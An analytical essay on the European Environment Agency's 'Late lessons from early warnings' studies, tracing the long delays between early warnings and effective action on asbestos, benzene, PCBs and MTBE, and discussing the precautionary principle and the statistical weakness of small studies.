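# Late responses to early warnings of environmental and health hazards, and what they teach about warnings on AI delegation

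## The comparative studies and the terms they use

Many products that harmed people or the environment drew credible warnings decades before anyone acted on them effectively. Leaded petrol is one example. *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts how refinery accidents in the United States in 1924 left workers dying in violent insanity. At a one-day "trial" of the new fuel in 1925, many experts warned that lead in petrol would harm public health. Companies sold it anyway, although there was an equally effective alcohol additive that experts considered cleaner. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, when it was putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year in both the United States and Europe, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

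An early warning is the first credible sign, published or officially reported, that a substance, product or practice may cause serious harm. The delay is the time from that warning to the first action that substantially reduces exposure. For leaded petrol, it was roughly fifty years. Whether such delays follow a pattern matters for warnings that nobody can yet confirm or rule out, such as the warning that people, firms and governments are handing too many tasks and decisions to AI systems. The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to the European Union and its member states, looked for a pattern in volumes published in 2001 and 2013.

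### How the agency built the two volumes

The first volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), contains fourteen histories. Seven cover overfishing, medical radiation, benzene, asbestos, the industrial chemicals PCBs, the halocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, and DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women. The other seven cover antibiotics as growth promoters in farm animals, sulphur dioxide and acid rain, the petrol additive MTBE, pollution of the Great Lakes, the ship paint ingredient TBT, growth hormones in cattle, and BSE, or mad cow disease.

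Specialists wrote the chapters without pay, and each answered the same four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning appear? What did regulators and others do or fail to do about it, and when? What were the costs and benefits, and on whom did they fall? What can later decision-makers learn? The editors, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), then distilled the authors' conclusions into twelve lessons under the guidance of the European Environment Agency's scientific committee. The volume covers dates and decisions much better than costs and benefits. In the chapter that sets out the lessons, the agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), the editors concede that the question about costs and benefits was the hardest, partly because most of the authors were technical experts with little background in economics.

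Most of the authors had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on halocarbons, had discovered the ozone hole. Peter Infante had carried out the first study to follow a group of benzene-exposed workers, and Michael Gilbertson had spent most of his career researching Great Lakes pollution and arguing for its clean-up. Two of the three authors on TBT worked for Greenpeace's research laboratories. The agency disclosed this involvement, asked them to draw conclusions in "the spirit of the times", without hindsight, and had peer reviewers read the chapters. Even so, deciding which report counts as the first credible warning takes judgement, and a scientist who spent years trying to get a hazard taken seriously will probably tend to choose an early one.

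The agency commissioned twenty more cases for the second volume, which is 750 pages long according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* (2013). The editorial team chose the topics with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of environmental and occupational health specialists. Authors were now given seven set questions. The introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that they were again people who had long been involved in their subjects.

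### The twelve lessons

Five of the lessons of 2001 concern knowledge. Regulators should allow for ignorance as well as calculable risks, fund long-term monitoring and research into early warnings, search for blind spots in the science, stop boundaries between disciplines from blocking learning, and use what workers, users and neighbours know. In one of the agency's examples, a satellite programme detected major ozone loss before 1985, but its analysts doubted the readings and set them aside. Scientists running an experiment for another purpose then confirmed the ozone hole more or less by accident. In another example, specialists in engines and air pollution shaped the assessment of MTBE and disregarded available evidence that it persisted in groundwater and spoiled the water's taste. Lay knowledge can also mislead. Asbestos workers used to point to the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas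 party as proof that the dust was harmless.

Another four lessons deal with how to appraise a product against its alternatives:

- test it under real conditions of use, including leaks, bad maintenance and rule-breaking;
- examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks;
- compare it with other ways of meeting the same need, and favour diverse and adaptable technologies;
- take account of the assumptions and values of different social groups.

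DES shows why claimed benefits need close scrutiny. Trials in 1953 showed that the drug did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of mothers, yet marketing continued. Bans came only 20 to 30 years later, after a rare vaginal cancer appeared in the daughters of treated women. The preference for diversity is a response to lock-in, a dependence that makes a product or practice hard to abandon even after people know of the harm. When several technologies serve the same need, an unexpected harm from one of them does less damage than it would in a near monopoly.

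The single lesson on independence is that regulators should keep their distance from interested parties but still gather information and opinion from everyone. The British body in charge of BSE answered to the industry first and to consumers second.

The last two lessons are about acting. The editors advise governments to find and reduce institutional obstacles, such as those behind the seventeen months that passed before Britain's agriculture ministry told the Department of Health about BSE. They also advise them to avoid "paralysis by analysis" and to reduce potential harm once they have reasonable grounds for concern. The editors recognise that this advice to act early is in tension with most of the other lessons, which call for more knowledge and a wider range of views. Around the Great Lakes, for example, wider research kept finding more possible causes for the crashes in bird populations,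 which made it harder to justify controlling any single chemical. The editors set no fixed point at which research should give way to action. They expect it to depend on how large the likely gains and losses are and on who bears them.

The 2013 volume reprinted the twelve lessons unchanged and added new cases and chapters. Some of the cases were old and settled, such as leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and tobacco smoke. Others, including mobile phones, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops, were still in dispute. The new chapters covered why businesses ignore warnings, how the law might compensate victims, and whether regulators often act on hazards that do not exist. The agency's conclusions also describe a pattern that may be called harm expansion. By the time strong evidence of a hazard arrives, scientists have usually found more kinds of harm than they first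 suspected, and sometimes harm at lower exposures. The volume also shows how little research money goes into looking for hazards. Research on possible hazards received around 1 per cent of the European Union's public research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology over the preceding decade, according to the conclusions, and around 3 per cent over the preceding two decades, according to David Gee's chapter, *More or less precaution?* (European Environment Agency, 2013).

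### Two kinds of error, three kinds of not knowing

A false negative is a real hazard that people treated as safe or did not act on effectively. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes most of the agency's cases as false negatives. A false negative often comes with false reassurance, a public claim of safety that the evidence at the time did not support.

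The opposite error is a false alarm, a warning of a hazard that proves not to exist, whether or not anyone regulated it. A regulatory false positive is a false alarm on which a government acted, as the United States did against swine flu in 1976. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, proposed a general definition of regulatory false positives. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the criteria they applied questionable. In its conclusions, the agency confuses the two terms. It reports that only four of 88 alleged false positives were "genuine false alarms", but the underlying analysis counted regulatory false positives and put alarms that nobody regulated in a separate category. The four therefore exclude any false alarm that governments rightly ignored.

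Both errors stem from incomplete knowledge, which the agency divides into three conditions. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, as they now can with asbestos dust. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. In the late 1960s, scientists could foresee that antibiotics in animal feed might breed bacteria resistant to the drugs used to treat people, but could not tell how likely this was. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. Nobody had considered the possibility of an ozone hole, let alone estimated its probability, before 1974, when chemists proposed a mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons (the best-known halocarbons) could destroy stratospheric ozone.

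The boundaries between these terms are less firm than the definitions suggest. The table of terms in the European Environment Agency's conclusions to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) lists asbestos as a known risk from 1965 and includes the cancers among its effects, while Gee's revised table of 2013 gives 1930 and names no disease. A substance can be a known risk for one illness and a matter of ignorance for another. The 2001 conclusions also distinguish ignorance across a whole society from ignorance among decision-makers, which better communication can cure because the knowledge already exists elsewhere.

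The editors admit that planning for ignorance sounds impossible, but they propose looking at properties that would make any unexpected harm worse. Chemists knew from the start that PCBs and chlorofluorocarbons were novel, long-lasting and likely to spread everywhere, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. These properties were a reason for care before anyone knew of a specific harm.

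### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when scientists and officials were trying to deal with dying forests, and the German clean air law of 1974 included it. The best-known wording is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, states may not treat gaps in the science "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" where damage to the environment threatens to be serious or irreversible. The Maastricht Treaty of the same year made the principle a basis of European environmental policy. Article 191(2) of the present Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union keeps it there, alongside preventive action, correcting damage at its source and making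 the polluter pay, but does not define it.

The Rio wording removes one excuse for inaction but does not specify how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Critics have read other versions as requiring none, citing a North Sea declaration of 1990 that calls for action "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Gee replies that evidence can make a link plausible without proving it, and that the principle is no longer needed once proof exists. His reading of the text seems right, though it leaves open how plausible the link has to be. The agency's working definition asks for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence" and a weighing of the pros and cons of both action and inaction, case by case. Strength of evidence here means how well supported a claim of harm must be before anyone acts on it, and a single law can require weak evidence for one purpose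 and strong evidence for another. Sweden's chemicals law of 1973 let regulators restrict a substance on scientific suspicion of risk, but required manufacturers of a suspected substance to show its safety beyond reasonable doubt.

The agency illustrates the term with a case that predates it. In September 1854, during a cholera outbreak in London, the physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died around Golden Square in six days had drawn water from the Broad Street pump. Most medical authorities believed that cholera travelled through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce the bacterium responsible until thirty years later. Snow recommended disabling the pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Had he been wrong, this would only have annoyed some residents. The outbreak was already declining by then, so the episode is better evidence that Snow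 reasoned well than that removing the handle saved many lives. Cholera also strikes within hours of exposure, whereas most of the agency's hazards have a latency, the time between exposure and visible harm, of decades, so nobody could have checked a decision about them as quickly.

### What the choice of cases leaves out

The agency picked the 2001 cases from well-known hazards whose effects science had largely established. The editors say that all fourteen are false negatives, so every warning in the volume came true. The cases can show who knew what, when they knew it, and what stopped them from acting. Because the selection excluded mistaken warnings, the cases cannot show how often warnings are right or what distinguishes a sound warning from an unsound one. For example, companies disputed the evidence in several cases, but they might dispute a mistaken warning just as hard.

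The editors tried to fill this gap by inviting industry representatives to submit false positives. They also discussed an American publication of 1998, *Facts versus fears*, which offered some 25 examples. They invited the people who had recommended it to submit the strongest half dozen, but those people declined. The editors attribute this to the weakness of the examples. They may be right, but a declined invitation is weak evidence that false positives are rare. A systematic search came only in the second volume.

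Gee counts five of the 34 cases in the two volumes as precautionary action rather than failure: the European ban on hormones in cattle feed, European rules on genetically modified organisms, France's early ban on TBT, its 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho and, "arguably", the belated European ban on some antibiotic growth promoters. In these cases governments acted before they had proof, but later evidence did not necessarily confirm the harm, and the dispute about harm from genetically modified crops was still open when Gee wrote. The same chapter also lists TBT among the hazards that met with late action, since France acted well before others did. Because the agency selected the cases, five in 34 is not an estimate of how often governments act early.

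## How long the delays lasted: asbestos, benzene and PCBs

Historians can dispute both when a delay began and when it ended. The agency's 2001 volume dates the earliest reports on asbestos, benzene and PCBs to the late 1890s. Effective restrictions came in the 1970s and 1980s, though the dates depend on the country and on what counts as effective.

### Asbestos

Miners at Thetford in Canada began digging white asbestos, or chrysotile, in 1879, and mines elsewhere later supplied the blue and brown types. Asbestos withstands heat, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than a hundred products from it. In *Asbestos*, their chapter of the 2001 volume, Gee and Greenberg date the first warning to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that were plainly injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London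 doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient whose lung disease he attributed to the dust, and in 1906 he described the case to a government inquiry. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. The British inquiry did not add asbestos to its causes of industrial disease, but by 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

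The first health study of asbestos workers appeared in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 people and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them. The share was 66 per cent among those with twenty years or more in the trade and zero among those with less than four. The inspectors examined only current employees and so missed anyone who had left through ill health, which means the true share was probably higher. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years.

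Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared in American, German and British journals during the 1930s and 1940s. Germany began compensating workers for the disease in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale, England, had ten times the expected risk. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and his colleagues reported on 47 patients from South Africa's mining districts with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. They traced the patients' histories and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two.

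In 1969, British regulations introduced a limit on factory dust but took no account of either cancer. Tighter limits and a licensing scheme followed in 1984, two years after a television documentary about a dying former factory worker. France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union told its members to do the same by 2005. By 2024, more than fifty countries had bans, according to EHS Today.

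The United States took longer. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a national ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck it down two years later. In March 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported or used. The rule prohibits the remaining commercial uses: diaphragms in chlorine plants, sheet gaskets in chemical production, brake blocks in the oil industry, replacement car brakes, and other gaskets and friction products (EPA, 2024). Imports for chlorine production had to stop at once, but companies have between five and twelve years to convert their plants, depending on how many they own (JD Supra, *EPA bans ongoing use of chrysotile*). The ban takes effect after two years for most sheet gaskets and after five for those used to make titanium dioxide (Mondaq, *EPA finalizes ban on ongoing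 uses of asbestos*).

In 2025 the agency announced that it would reconsider the rule, then dropped the plan three weeks later, as E&E News reported in *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. Chemical industry associations still wanted a weaker rule, while a trade union and a group of public health organisations wanted a stronger one. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all their petitions. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) held that none had proved standing, a concrete injury that entitles a party to sue. The ban remains in force, but the court did not rule on whether it is sound, and another panel of the same court had recently overturned a similar rule on its merits. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that asbestos already in place remains unregulated. That includes material in homes, schools and workplaces. The Asbestos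 Disease Awareness Organization, one of the losing petitioners, says this material is the subject of a separate regulatory effort.

### Benzene

Benzene is a cheap and very effective solvent for rubber, and it damages bone marrow. Infante's *Benzene* dates the first warnings to 1897, when Carl Santesson, a Swedish professor of pharmacology, described aplastic anaemia (a failure of the marrow to make enough blood cells) in women at a factory. Two French doctors also reported haemorrhaging in a young dry-cleaning worker that year. Mehlman's chronology lists nine women in the Swedish report, four of whom died within one to four months of starting work with benzene.

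Industry used far more benzene during and after the First World War, and poisonings multiplied. In 1926 a survey of twelve American plants found abnormally low white blood cell counts in 32 per cent of the workers. The first published case of leukaemia from benzene followed in 1928. By 1939 several groups of investigators were urging manufacturers to switch to other solvents. By then some poisonings had occurred at concentrations of 25 and even 10 parts per million (ppm).

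The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists nevertheless recommended a limit of 100 ppm in 1946, then cut it to 50 in 1947, 35 in 1948 and 25 in 1957. A review that Harvard's School of Public Health prepared for the American Petroleum Institute in 1948 concluded that "the only absolutely safe concentration for benzene is zero", but recommended 50 ppm or less. According to Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023), the warning that only zero was safe had little if any effect. In 1961 Turkish shoemakers switched from a petroleum-based glue to benzene because benzene was cheaper, and an epidemic of aplastic anaemia and leukaemia followed.

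In 1977 Infante's study of benzene workers found five to ten times the normal risk of leukaemia at exposures generally within the limits of the time. The US Department of Labor immediately tried to lower the legal limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm, but industry challenges and a 1980 Supreme Court decision delayed the new limit until 1987. Infante and a co-author later estimated that this last decade of delay alone would cause 275 deaths from leukaemia and multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

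Benzene remains legal. Petrol contains it, and chemical companies use it as a raw material. The law restricts how much of it workers may breathe, and the American limit is still 1 ppm.

### PCBs

Manufacturers valued polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) because the chemicals insulate well and tolerate high temperatures. Manufacturers first used PCBs in transformers and capacitors, and later in hydraulic fluids, paints, sealants and carbonless copy paper. World output from 1929 to 1988, excluding China and the Soviet Union, was 1.5 million tonnes.

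Janna Koppe and Jane Keys's chapter for the European Environment Agency begins its list of harms in 1899, when doctors identified chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease, in workers who handled chlorinated chemicals. In 1936 several workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York developed the disease. Three died, and autopsies on two revealed severe liver damage. The company asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate, and he found the same liver damage in test rats. He presented the results to manufacturers and health officials at a meeting in 1937, and published them.

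Little happened for three decades. Then in 1966 Søren Jensen, a Swedish chemist looking for the pesticide DDT, found unknown molecules in the muscle of sea eagles. The molecules survived boiling in concentrated sulphuric acid, and he needed two more years to show that they were PCBs. In 1968 a heating pipe in a Japanese factory apparently leaked PCBs into rice oil and poisoned about 1,800 people.

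Sweden banned open uses of PCBs, such as in paints and sealants, in 1972, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked its members to do the same in 1973. A US law of 1976 phased out nearly all uses, and American production ended in 1979. Some eastern European countries kept producing PCBs on a large scale until the mid-1980s. A European directive of 1996 required member states to eliminate PCBs by 2010, and a global treaty, the Stockholm Convention, now bans production.

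Old equipment containing PCBs stayed in use after these measures. The Ecologist's *PCBs and the precautionary principle* (2007) cited an estimate that 66 per cent of all PCBs ever made were still in service. Twenty years after American production stopped, Belgian farmers unknowingly gave chickens feed contaminated with 8 to 50 litres of PCBs and related compounds, probably from illegally dumped transformers.

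### How the end point changes the count

The table gives the time to the first regulation and the delay itself, which runs to the first effective restriction. PCBs appear twice because their starting date is very uncertain.

| Substance | Early warning | First regulation | Years to first regulation | Effective restriction | Delay in years | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931, dust rules for manufacturing | 33 | 1984, licensing and tighter limits | 86 | 1999 |
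| Benzene (United States) | 1897 | by 1977, legal limit of 10 ppm | at most 80 | 1987, legal limit of 1 ppm | 90 | none |
| PCBs, counted from the first chloracne | 1899 | 1972, Swedish ban on open uses | 73 | 1979, end of US production | 80 | 2010 (European Union) |
| PCBs, counted from Drinker's results | 1937 | 1972 | 35 | 1979 | 42 | 2010 (European Union) |

Measuring the delay for asbestos to 1984 instead of 1931 more than doubles it, from 33 years to 86. The regulations of 1931 did so little that stopping there makes the authorities look quicker than they were. But choosing 1984 is also a judgement. Stopping at the regulations of 1969 would shorten the delay to 71 years, though they ignored people who worked with asbestos products outside the factories, and European imports stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980. According to Taenzer's *Asbestos*, worldwide sales also peaked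 in 1980, 82 years after Deane's report.

Bans are a poor end point for measuring delays because governments often impose them after most use has ended. A British inquiry recommended a ban on blue asbestos in 1979, after the industry had withdrawn it. Measuring to the American rule of 2024 would give a delay of 126 years, but American use had been falling for decades. The American government had also tightened exposure limits for construction workers in 1986 and 1994, as eLCOSH's *What They Knew, When They Knew it* records.

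Recommended limits are no better as an end point for measuring a delay. The delay for benzene is 49 years if we count to the first recommended limit, but that limit was ten times a concentration that had already poisoned someone.

The length of a delay can depend as much on the starting date chosen as on the end date. British ministers regulated asbestos dust one year after Merewether and Price reported, and Sweden restricted PCBs six years after Jensen first saw his unknown molecules. In both cases, most of the time passed between the first ambiguous report and the first study that was hard to dismiss. In Britain, this period took up 32 of the 33 years before regulation. Benzene is an exception, since the 1926 survey was clear enough but did not lead to a binding limit for decades.

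### Hindsight and the first report

Deane's 1898 report seems prophetic to readers who know what asbestos did, but her contemporaries had to judge it without that knowledge. Asbestos work was one of four dusty trades she was writing about, and the medical evidence was some cases of injured lungs and a microscope examination showing that the dust was sharp and jagged. She also conceded that reliable mortality statistics, which she called the only convincing proof in less obvious cases, were almost impossible to obtain for any given factory.

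Murray had even less evidence. It came from one patient, a man of 33, who said that the nine people working in the carding room when he started there had all died at around thirty. Murray told the inquiry that he had only the man's word for it. Tuberculosis and pneumonia continued to complicate the diagnosis of asbestos disease for decades. Modern accounts of the French report of 1906 give different death tolls. Gee and Greenberg give some 50 deaths, while *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (Times Higher Education, 2001) gives 16 in a factory's first five years.

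Hindsight also affects how historians pick their dates. They start from a proven hazard and search backwards for the earliest report of it, and if they search long enough they will usually find one. Mehlman's chronology of benzene lists a death from inhaling the vapour in 1862, a hospital report on acute poisoning in 1878 and another death in 1889. Starting in 1862 would add 35 years to the delay, although a death from a single large dose is weak evidence of the danger of daily work with a solvent. The PCB chapter's date of 1899 is weaker, because mass production did not begin until thirty years later and the chloracne of 1899 must have come from other chlorinated compounds. Even the Halowax workers had handled both PCBs and chlorinated naphthalenes, so their illness alone could not show which was to blame.

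The timeline in the asbestos chapter has a small example of the same problem. Under 1911 it lists "reasonable grounds" for suspicion, based on experiments with rats, but that phrase comes from a memorandum Merewether published in 1933, after his own survey had settled the question. At the time, the Factory Department pressed for better ventilation in the dustiest processes, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to go further.

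Infante's chapter has a similar weak point. He finds it incomprehensible that Swedish raincoat manufacturers could plead ignorance when benzene poisoned 60 of their workers in 1940 and 1941, since the victims of 1897 had worked in the same industry. But he writes on his opening page that those women made bicycle tyres, and McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Tale of Benzene Poisoning and a Snake Snaring Its Own Tail* also places them in a tyre factory. If they did work there, a raincoat manufacturer could more plausibly have missed the report of their poisoning, though medical journals had published many others by then.

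None of this excuses the failure to investigate. Nobody checked the story about the carding room, though an official could have asked the factory for the names of the nine workers. The European Environment Agency notes that techniques for monitoring workers' health already existed, and that nobody collated the scattered cases of benzene poisoning either. The reports of 1898 to 1906 gave Britain good reason to survey its asbestos workers, though probably not to ban asbestos. When the survey was finally done, examining 363 workers was enough to establish the hazard.

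### Latency and the count of the dead

On average, mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and lung cancer appears after 20 to 25 years. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who studied and trained at the Middlesex Hospital in London between 1966 and 1973, when damaged pipe insulation was shedding blue asbestos into the tunnels under the building. He died of mesothelioma at 47, and his family received £1.15 million in compensation in May 2000.

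The number of deaths in any year therefore depends on exposures decades earlier. In the mid-1990s asbestos cancers were killing around 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the number was rising, even though European imports had fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993, about an eighth of their 1980 level. The same lag had kept deaths low while imports were climbing. A government that waits for the death count to show how dangerous a product is will find out after most of the exposure has happened.

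When the American physician Irving Selikoff studied insulation workers, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. Factories change in that time, so the asbestos industry could always say it had since improved the conditions the findings described. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna".

A 1999 forecast put mesothelioma cases in the European Union at about 250,000 over the next 35 years. Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from mesothelioma, lung cancer and asbestosis together. The low end of that range is almost certainly too low, because it only matches the forecast for mesothelioma alone. For the United States, the National Law Review reports an estimate of 40,000 deaths a year in its account of the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's objections to delaying the ban. That is hard to reconcile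 with the European range, since even 400,000 deaths over 35 years is only about 11,400 a year in a larger population. The main difference may be how many lung cancers each estimate attributes to asbestos rather than smoking, and neither figure can be trusted much beyond its order of magnitude.

Deaths from asbestos continue for decades after a ban, because mesothelioma develops on average about 40 years after first exposure. Someone first exposed in Britain in 1999, the year of the ban, would on average develop the disease around 2039, if at all. For an American chlorine worker first exposed in 2036, when the longest phase-out ends, the year would be about 2076. The benefits of a ban are equally delayed, so a Dutch estimate of the lives an earlier ban would have saved runs to 2030.

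Latency cannot explain all three delays, however. Some benzene workers fell ill within weeks of starting their jobs and died within months, yet regulators took 90 years to impose an effective limit.

### How the known harm grew

Asbestos is the clearest case of a hazard whose known harms grew over time. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* dates the discovery of its link to asbestosis to between 1906 and 1929, to lung cancer to 1955, and to mesothelioma to 1960. The 1955 date is that of Doll's study, but German officials had accepted the link to lung cancer in 1938. The American rule of 2024 adds cancers of the larynx and ovary.

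More people also turned out to be at risk. Asbestosis and lung cancer mostly struck people with ten or more years of exposure, but a few months seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma. The South African patients included people who had played on waste dumps as children. In London, researchers found cases among people who had lived with an asbestos worker or within half a mile of a factory. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five and smoking alone by ten, but asbestos workers who smoked had more than fifty times the normal risk.

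Latency helps explain the order of these discoveries. Lung damage severe enough for a factory inspector to notice came first, then a cancer that takes 20 to 25 years to appear, then one that takes 40. The agency found that obvious acute effects also came before less obvious chronic ones for benzene and PCBs, sometimes by many decades. It warns against treating this as a rule, since no acute effects came before mad cow disease or the damage to the ozone layer.

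Evidence that PCBs were harmful came first from workers' skin and livers, then from wildlife, and later from children. By the 1970s nearly 80 per cent of female seals in the Baltic were infertile, and researchers linked damage to their wombs to pollutants, particularly PCBs. In the 1990s, among 11-year-olds whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish from Lake Michigan, those with high exposure before birth were more than twice as likely to be two years behind in reading. A Dutch study of 400 mothers and babies found effects on attention at background levels of exposure. The Dutch researchers also saw neurological effects at 18 months, but these had gone by 42 months.

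Tests on the commercial product had also understated the danger. There are 209 possible PCBs, and some of the more toxic ones become concentrated as they pass up the food chain. Mink that ate PCBs in contaminated fish from the Great Lakes suffered about as much harm as mink that ate three times the quantity in a commercial mixture.

For benzene, the main change was that harm was found at lower and lower doses. Early poisonings mostly involved 200 to 1,000 ppm, the 1939 cases included exposures as low as 10 ppm, and by the late 1990s a study of Chinese workers reported blood cancers at around 1 ppm, the American legal limit. The number of deaths to expect at that limit is much less certain. Regulators estimated 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers over a working life. Another analyst, who counted only some types of leukaemia, estimated between 0.02 and 5.1. Infante's later figure, which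 includes lymphomas, is 54. He rejects the lowest estimates because the company had removed some death records from the period they cover, but he is also defending his own study.

First estimates of harm tend to cover only the quick, obvious effects in the most heavily exposed people, and for these three substances they were far too low. That does not justify scaling up every early estimate, because the agency's selection left out substances whose suspected harms shrank on closer study. Researchers also study proven hazards more, and so find more effects.

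Gee and Greenberg conclude, more modestly, that cutting dust to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers nobody yet knew about. This holds only if the cut is deep enough. The British limit of 1969 was meant to prevent only asbestosis, but the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get it even at that level.

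## Why early evidence was judged too weak

A single survey settled whether asbestos dust was harming British workers. Most early warnings were never tested this way, were tested in studies that were too small, or went to experts in the wrong field. Officials also often asked for as much proof as a scientist would want before accepting a cause, although their decisions required less.

### Evidence that nobody gathered

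When nobody has measured a harm, officials can mistake the lack of evidence for a good sign, as the British government did with BSE before anyone had done the relevant research. The European Environment Agency suspects that people assumed serious effects would come to light by themselves, in time to correct them. That assumption is badly wrong for a cancer that appears 40 years after exposure. Even when the Swann committee, which advised the British government on antibiotics in farming, explicitly warned of resistant bacteria in the late 1960s, nobody followed up its concerns until the 1990s.

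Most research on hazards covers familiar ones. Philippe Grandjean, an environmental health researcher who wrote a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, and his colleagues searched the 2000 to 2009 issues of 78 journals. They found 8,926 articles linked to lead and 4,399 linked to mercury. Thirteen widely produced chemicals that American regulators had listed as most in need of study had 352 links in total, and five of them had none.

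Grandjean blames ordinary incentives for the concentration of research on metals such as lead and mercury. Laboratories already own the instruments that measure metals, students extend their supervisors' work, and funders like projects with predictable results. He counts his many papers on lead and mercury as part of the problem. He also points out that opponents of regulation kept citing the remaining uncertainties about both metals, which created demand for more studies.

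### What a small study can miss

Suppose a factory's workforce would normally average 2 cases of a certain cancer during a study, and the work doubles that average to 4. The actual count will vary by chance. For rare, independent events, the probability of exactly *k* cases when the average is *m* is e^(−m) × m^k / k! (the Poisson formula).

By convention, researchers report an excess only if chance alone would produce a count that high less than 5 per cent of the time. With an average of 2 cases, chance produces 5 or more 5.3 per cent of the time and 6 or more 1.7 per cent of the time, so researchers need at least 6 cases to report an excess. But if a factory doubles its workers' risk, raising the true average to 4, a study will find 6 or more cases only about 21 per cent of the time. In nearly four studies out of five, researchers would report "no significant excess" despite the doubled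 risk.

That report should change hardly anyone's mind. A study like this one reports no significant excess 98 per cent of the time if the factory is safe and 79 per cent of the time if the rate has doubled. Someone who had thought a doubled rate and a normal rate equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubled rate only from 50 per cent to 44.

Larger studies do much better at detecting the same doubling:

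| Cases normally expected | Average if the rate doubles | Cases needed to report an excess | Chance of finding that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% |

Researchers usually plan a study to have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Here that would take a workforce about five times as large or a much longer follow-up, and a small industry may not have that many workers. Poor records reduce the chance further. If half the people listed as exposed had really worked in clean offices, the average would fall from 4 to 3 and the chance of detection from 21 per cent to 8 per cent.

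Grandjean recommends reporting the range of effects the data allow, as well as whether the result passed the 5 per cent test. If the factory study found 4 cases, the range would run from about half to five times the normal rate. He suggests that regulators look at the upper end as a plausible worst case. This is much more informative than "not significant", but regulators who relied only on the upper end would treat the least-studied products as the most dangerous.

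Wildlife monitoring has the same weakness. Grandjean cites an assessment which found that monitoring programmes would miss 55 per cent of steep declines in polar bears and 72 to 90 per cent of those in various whales. These percentages are alarming, but they measure how often a steep decline would go unnoticed. Grandjean misreads them as the size a decline must reach to be detected when he infers that more than half the world's polar bears would have to disappear before anyone could call the loss significant.

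### Specialists in the wrong subject

A large study does not help if the people assessing a product never ask the question it answers. Oil companies began replacing lead with MTBE in the 1970s because it was cheap, mixed easily with petrol and stopped engines knocking. It also adds oxygen to the fuel, which helps it burn more completely. American use rose steeply after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require oxygen-adding additives. Earlier that year, the magazine *Chemical Week* had already called MTBE the fastest-growing chemical in the world (McGarity 2004).

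MTBE also dissolves easily in water, travels through the ground about as fast as the water does, and breaks down very slowly. It has a strong smell that some people can detect at 5 micrograms per litre. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, in *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*, traced part of this knowledge to studies from 1954 showing that ethers, the chemical family MTBE belongs to, resist biological breakdown, a finding that was in textbooks by 1960. They found no document showing that anyone applied it to MTBE when the chemical came into use, so their view that competent chemists could have foreseen the problem is a reasonable inference.

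The first direct warnings came in 1990, when two teams published laboratory results on MTBE in groundwater. One of the researchers, Erik Arvin of the Technical University of Denmark, told the Danish environment agency about the findings. The agency saw no problem, because it believed that tanks leaked little and had rarely found petrol ingredients in groundwater. But its experience with other ingredients was a poor guide to MTBE, which dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly.

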